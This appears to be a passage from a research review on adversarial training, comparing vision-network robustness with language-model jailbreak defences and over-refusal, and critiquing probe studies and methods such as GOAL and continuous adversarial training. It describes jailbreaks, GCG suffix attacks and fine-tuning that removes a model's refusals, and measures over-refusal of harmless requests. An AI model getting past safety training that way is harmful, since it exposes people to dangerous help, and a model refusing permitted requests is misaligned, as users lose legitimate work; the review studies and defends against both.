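On two-class tasks, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. On ten-class tasks, it lowered F by up to 60%, especially in early layers. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one without it has to drop some.

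This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found signs of fewer features in ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, Bereska and colleagues found that ResNet-18 lost features in its early layers but gained many in its later ones. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a loss of features in the late layers can't be the general cause of the drop in accuracy.

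### Evidence on clean accuracy

Several studies come closer to testing whether sparsity itself affects clean accuracy, and they point in different directions.

Khaitan and Banerjee found that sparsity and class separation occur together in normally trained networks. They measured each connection as the product of a weight and an activation, and counted how many were large enough to matter for each class. Training on correct labels made these connections sparser, and training on random labels made them denser. When they gave an Inception network stylised ImageNet images, the connections became denser and the average separation between classes fell from 0.365 to 0.064. These images were not adversarial, and a network that performs badly on unfamiliar images might show both changes without one causing the other.

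In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled interference by placing a narrow layer before the final layer of a vision transformer. They measured interference as the average absolute cosine similarity between the final layer's weight vectors for different classes.

| Units in the narrow layer, CIFAR-10 | Interference | Clean accuracy |
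|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.3% |

Clean accuracy was lower here when interference was higher, but the narrow layer also limits what the network can represent. In a ResNet-50, interference followed the same trend while clean accuracy varied less, so interference alone does not determine accuracy.

*Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020) describes attacks that activate more units to waste energy on hardware that skips zeros, while keeping the classification correct. Dense activations are therefore not enough to cause errors. Defending against these attacks lowered clean accuracy, with a 4% loss for even an 8% reduction in the attack's effect on sparsity.

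Sparser gradients, by contrast, can occur with little drop in clean accuracy. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ResNet-18 networks trained with small attack budgets had clean accuracy comparable to normal training, although fewer pixels had a noticeable effect on the loss. This sparsity is in the input gradient, and a network could have it with any number of active units.

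The most direct test is *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and replaces values close to a feature's mean with the mean itself, removing small variations that an attacker could use. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with either PGD or TRADES, this improved robust accuracy and maintained clean accuracy, so the small variations evidently carried little information about clean images. But the method makes features sparse around their mean, not around zero, so it need not reduce the number of active units. Because it is applied after adversarial training, it also can't show whether denser activations lowered the network's clean accuracy in the first place.

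## Harmless prompts that language models represent like harmful ones

For a chat model, the closest counterpart to clean accuracy is how often it helps with harmless requests. The counterpart to robustness is how often it refuses harmful ones, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts written or altered to get past the refusal. Training a model to resist jailbreaks often makes it refuse harmless requests too, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. These "over-refusals" resemble a detector's false positives. Some researchers attribute them to overlap, because the model's embeddings of such requests lie close to those of harmful ones.

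### Where the comparison with images breaks down

An attacked image differs from its original by a few steps per colour value, so its true class stays the same. Jailbreaks are not limited to such small changes. *MIXAT* (2025), which proposes a training method for language models, contrasts subtle changes to images with attacks that rephrase a whole request or append an optimised suffix. A rephrased request may share few words with the original, and no single number like ε measures how much the attacker has changed it.

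Over-refused prompts also aren't attacked inputs, since nobody altered them to fool the model. If they lie among harmful prompts, that is class overlap, whereas a jailbreak that lies among harmless prompts would be wrong-class overlap.

The label-conflict argument still applies. Harmful prompts, which are labeled "refuse" in training, correspond to the attacked trucks, and harmless prompts in the same region correspond to the clean birds. If the harmful prompts outweigh the harmless ones in the loss, the model learns to refuse both.

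### A probe that takes harmless prompts for malicious ones

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, tested for overlap in three chat models (Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they took the embedding of the prompt's last token, which can carry information from the whole prompt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's embeddings as input and leave the model unchanged, to tell 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary ones. The probes did this accurately at many layers.

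The same probes classified 100 over-refused prompts much as they classified malicious ones. The result was the same with 1,000 prompts of each kind. Over-refused prompts also had a higher cosine similarity to malicious prompts than ordinary prompts did.

This shows that over-refused prompts fall on the malicious side of one boundary, which is weaker than showing that they overlap with malicious prompts. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for alarming words and one for harmful intent. Ordinary prompts are at (0, 0), malicious ones at (3, 1) and over-refused ones at (3, 0). The best boundary between ordinary and malicious prompts relies mostly on the first number, so it puts the over-refused prompts with the malicious ones. A probe trained to distinguish over-refused from malicious prompts could separate them perfectly using the second number. Zhang and colleagues did not train such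 a probe. Their other evidence includes a PCA plot of Llama 3, but in the final layer its two dimensions cover only 47% of the variance.

### Giving overlapping prompts less weight

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose builds on a defence that erases the model's embeddings of harmful content. Training turns each harmful example's new embedding until it is at right angles to the old one, while a second loss holds the embeddings of refusals and ordinary conversations in place. The worry is that over-refused prompts get pushed along with their harmful neighbours. The method therefore gives harmful example i in a batch the weight

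> wᵢ = exp(−cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ / T)

where cᵢ is its cosine similarity to the average over-refused prompt and T controls how uneven the weights are. Harmful examples that resemble over-refused prompts count for less. A further change puts the beginning of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so that the model has more than the prompt to go on when it learns to refuse.

The table gives average attack success and over-refusal rates; lower is better for both. RB is an earlier erasure-based defence, and XB moves over-refused prompts away from the region associated with refusal.

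| Training | Llama 3: attacks | Llama 3: over-refusal | Mistral: attacks | Mistral: over-refusal | Qwen2.5: attacks | Qwen2.5: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.71% | 40.31% | 46.06% | 13.51% | 18.13% | 15.12% |
| RB | 5.46% | 75.96% | 3.95% | 81.08% | 7.94% | 64.86% |
| XB | 11.33% | 41.84% | 10.98% | 27.37% | 17.11% | 15.00% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.61% | 25.36% | 12.17% | 21.04% | 17.07% | 14.81% |

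On Llama 3, the method improved safety and reduced over-refusal compared with the original model. On Mistral, it greatly improved safety but moderately increased over-refusal, and on Qwen2.5 it changed very little.

It is less clear that the gains come from treating overlapping prompts differently. With the weighting alone, over-refusal on the benchmark OR-Bench fell from 74.67% to 54.59% on Llama 3 and from 49.96% to 30.40% on Mistral. But the weights in the formula add up to 1, so they average a quarter in a batch of four, whereas each example in the unweighted loss has a weight of 1. Unless the code corrects for this, the weighting also reduces the whole erasing loss to about a quarter, which could reduce refusals by itself. On Mistral, the best setting was T = 4, at which no weight in a batch can be more than 1.65 times another and most would be nearly equal. Attack success on one benchmark,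 HarmBench, also rose from 11.25% to 26.25%, as one would expect from weaker safety training.

The choice of T mattered more on Llama 3. Over-refusal on OR-Bench was 54.59% at T = 2 and 70.35% at T = 4. The weights are fairly even at both values, so some of this large difference may be chance.

### Separation in the full hidden space

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trained a probe to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 over-refused ones using the full embeddings of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers. The table gives the probe's AUC (0.5 is chance) and a separation ratio, which is the squared distance between the two group averages divided by the average squared distance of prompts from their own group's average. 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

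| Layer | Probe AUC | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 (0.574 to 0.650) | 0.052 (0.041 to 0.065) |
| 5 | 0.684 (0.649 to 0.718) | 0.087 (0.071 to 0.105) |
| 9 | 0.761 (0.742 to 0.791) | 0.219 (0.193 to 0.248) |
| 13 | 0.858 (0.837 to 0.871) | 0.357 (0.345 to 0.372) |
| 17 | 0.737 (0.712 to 0.761) | 0.311 (0.294 to 0.321) |
| 21 | 0.716 (0.683 to 0.718) | 0.288 (0.277 to 0.296) |
| 25 | 0.686 (0.675 to 0.705) | 0.259 (0.248 to 0.269) |
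| 29 | 0.678 (0.663 to 0.691) | 0.207 (0.194 to 0.218) |

Separation peaks at layer 13 and then declines, but the overlap is substantial even at the peak. If the probe's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would misclassify about 22% of prompts at layer 13 and 37% at layer 29, near the output.

The published intervals look too narrow. For 200 prompts of each kind, a standard approximation gives about ±0.05 at layer 29, but the published interval is about ±0.014. Even with the wider interval, the fall from 0.858 to 0.678 is much too large to be sampling error.

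The probe probably understates how separable the groups are, because it learned from only 320 prompts in each round and each embedding has 4,096 numbers. A deep layer might also keep the distinction in a form that a flat boundary can't use. The label "over-refused" here means only that a prompt is likely to be refused. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 26% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and 55% of those in PHTest, another over-refusal benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the prompts it refused lay closer to the harmful ones than the prompts it answered did.

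### Taking the refusal directions out of the gradient

Chen and colleagues also examined how training on harmful prompts affects over-refused ones. For an over-refused prompt, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. One small training step on harmful prompts, with learning rate η, changes m by about

> η · (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful

The first two terms are the gradients of the loss on the over-refused prompt, the first with a refusal as the target and the second with a helpful answer. The third is the average gradient on the harmful prompts. If learning to refuse harmful prompts resembles learning to refuse this prompt more than learning to answer it, m goes up, which is the label conflict at the level of a single update. In three models, a condition that guarantees this rise for small enough steps held for 70% to 84% of over-refused prompts, but the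 predicted changes correlated only weakly with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37).

The gradients from harmful prompts were concentrated in a few directions, with ten holding 78% of their squared length. This is partly because refusals are similar to one another. Ordinary prompts gave 57% when paired with the same refusals and 29% when paired with helpful answers.

The remedy, GOAL, fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 over-refused prompts, with helpful answers for the last two groups. Before each update, it removes those ten directions from the gradients of the over-refused prompts only. For 70% to 76% of these prompts, a step along the removed part of the gradient would raise the probability of a refusal by more than that of the helpful answer. GOAL also uses a contrastive loss to push harmful and over-refused embeddings apart in the final layer.

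The table gives the share of over-refused prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered. One control removes ten random directions, and the other removes the ten main directions from ordinary prompts.

| Training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest | OKTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0% | 26.5% | 55.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.8% | 66.0% | 91.0% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
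| Random directions removed | 84.9% | 59.7% | 86.8% | 88.3% | 85.8% |
| Ordinary-prompt directions removed | 79.6% | 51.2% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Harmful-prompt directions removed | 92.0% | 72.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 88.9% |
| Contrastive loss only | 90.7% | 69.0% | 90.0% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| GOAL (both parts) | 95.1% | 77.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 90.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 prompts, which accounts for about 40 of the 50 points gained on OR-Bench-Hard. The overlap in the original model therefore did not stop it from learning to answer these prompts. The GOAL model was hardly less safe than the original, and both responded safely to 96% of harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

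The controls support the choice of directions, but the one that removes ten random directions from the gradient gave a puzzling result. The share of answered prompts fell by 6.4 points on OR-Bench-Hard, while repeated runs of ordinary fine-tuning varied by less than a point. The fine-tuning adjusts over a million parameters, so removing ten random directions should take away less than 0.001% of the gradient's squared length. That should leave training almost unchanged, so something else about that run must have differed.

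It is also unclear whether GOAL works by reducing overlap. Chen and colleagues show the embeddings after training only in a PCA plot and report no new AUC values. Removing the gradient directions had a slightly larger effect than the contrastive loss on four of the five benchmarks, although only the contrastive loss rewards separation.

A simpler approach is to give all harmful prompts less weight, and Zhang and colleagues' formula may do something close to this by accident. When Chen and colleagues halved that weight, the model answered 68.6% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, up from 66.0%, but safety on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%.

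Newer models may have less over-refusal to fix. Qwen3-8B answered 84.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard before any of this training, and GOAL raised that to 86.1%.

### Over-refusals that lie among answered prompts

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a different arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, sometimes with alarming text to work on. A refusal to translate a question about making chlorine gas counted as over-refusal, because translation is a harmless task. (Not everyone would call that refusal a mistake.)

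The embeddings grouped mainly by task. At layer 12, the silhouette score for tasks was 0.45, which indicates fairly distinct clusters. Within a task, the score for refused versus answered prompts never exceeded 0.17. Over-refused translation requests therefore lay among answered translation requests rather than in a separate region with the harmful prompts.

The direction from answered to over-refused prompts also differed from the direction from answered to harmful ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17. When Maskey and colleagues removed the harmful-refusal direction from the model's embeddings, over-refusal fell from 55% to 25%, but refusal of harmful prompts fell further, from 65% to 20%. Adjusting the embeddings separately for each task eliminated over-refusal but still cut refusal of harmful prompts to 30%. The sample included only 48 over-refusals, all from two tasks.

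A probe perfectly distinguished over-refused prompts from harmful ones, starting in the early layers. Maskey and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the two groups came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have picked up wording. Chen and colleagues' lower AUC of 0.612 at layer 1 supports the warning, although the models differ. A first layer has done very little processing, so a perfect score there reflects differences between the prompts more than how the model represents harm.

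### Separable prompts without safety training

The wording problem also affects probing, a common way to check whether safety training has survived an attack. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 harmful examples each. With 100 examples, Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing at least 92% of harmful requests to refusing none. Yet a probe trained on the original models still separated harmful from benign prompts in the fine-tuned ones, with AUCs between 0.750 and 0.995 across the six models.

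This separability doesn't show that safety training is intact, because most of it comes from pretraining. Lee and colleagues ran the same test on three base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse anything, and got AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models built from them. Much of the separability is available from the words alone, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.834 to 0.846.

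These were harmful and benign prompts, which are easier to tell apart than harmful and over-refused ones. The result is still relevant to Zhang and colleagues' first step, because accurate probes there don't show that the models learned the distinction from safety training. Chen and colleagues also give no word-counting baseline, so it is hard to say how much of their 0.858 peak reflects an understanding of intent.

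A probe can lose accuracy at a fixed threshold even when its AUC stays high. Lee and colleagues kept the probe's original threshold and found that its accuracy after the attack was 60% or less in 49 of 72 tests. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher than benign ones, but the scores of both groups had shifted, often to the same side of the threshold. If a model uses a fixed threshold to decide when to refuse, a similar shift could stop it from refusing without any increase in overlap.

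### Adversarial training on token embeddings

Searching for real jailbreak prompts during training is slow because text can change only one whole token at a time. Continuous adversarial training avoids the search by shifting the vectors that represent the input tokens. PGD can find the worst shift quickly, as it does with pixels. Miyato and colleagues trained text classifiers on shifted word embeddings in a similar way, but they could attack every text, whereas continuous adversarial training attacks only the harmful prompts.

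Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the loss in two parts. With e for the token embeddings of a harmful prompt, training minimises the average of

> α · [ log p(harmful answer | e + δ) − log p(safe answer | e + δ) ] − log p(normal answer | harmless prompt)

The shift δ makes the harmful answer as likely as possible while moving each token's vector by at most ε. The last term, the utility loss, uses ordinary conversations, with no attack, to keep the model useful.

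The utility loss should in principle protect ordinary performance, because the model never has to answer a harmless prompt under attack, but it protects only the kinds of prompt it contains. If few of its conversations sound dangerous, it does little to stop the model from refusing harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### What continuous training costs

Fu and Wang measured usefulness as the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older reference model's, adjusted for length. The last two columns give the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised suffix.

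| Model | Preferred, before | Preferred, after | GCG success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.86% | 36.66% | 84.6% | 12.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.96% | 15.76% | 74.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.70% | 67.51% | 41.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.99% | 45.71% | 11.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.14% | 77.07% | 71.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 63.96% | 41.75% | 41.8% | 18.0% |

Usefulness fell on all six models, by between 14 and 75 points. Fu and Wang's own variant adds a penalty on uneven singular values in the embedding matrix, which makes the matrix stretch different directions more equally. It raised usefulness to 65.13% for Vicuna and 29.09% for Mistral, but lowered it for the other four models. The variant also used α = 0.1 instead of 0.5, which gives the attacked prompts less weight. Changing the penalty's strength had no consistent effect, so the gains on Vicuna and Mistral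 may come from the smaller α.

*MIXAT* reports a large drop on a measure labelled XST, which appears to be the share of XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts that the model answers. The drop is much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The paper's own method applies continuous shifts to prompts already rephrased as jailbreaks. The last column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks worked.

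| Training | Llama3-8B: MMLU | Llama3-8B: XST | Zephyr-7B: MMLU | Zephyr-7B: XST | Zephyr-7B: any attack works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 98.0% | 56.2% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Continuous shifts | 58.0% | 48.4% | 54.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Rephrased prompts | 60.2% | 84.4% | 56.4% | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| Both combined | 59.1% | 40.0% | 55.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |

Continuous training lowered knowledge scores by two or three points but roughly halved the number of answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The overlap account predicts this pattern, because the prompts closest to harmful ones should be affected most. However, a stronger defence didn't always mean fewer answers. On Zephyr, the model trained with the combined method was far more robust than the one trained with continuous shifts alone, and it also answered more of the XST prompts.

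Neither *MIXAT* nor Fu and Wang attribute the drop in performance on harmless prompts to overlap. Fu and Wang's results would also be harder to explain by overlap, because most of their test instructions are everyday requests that don't resemble harmful ones. A judge's preference can't show whether the models refused those requests or answered them badly.
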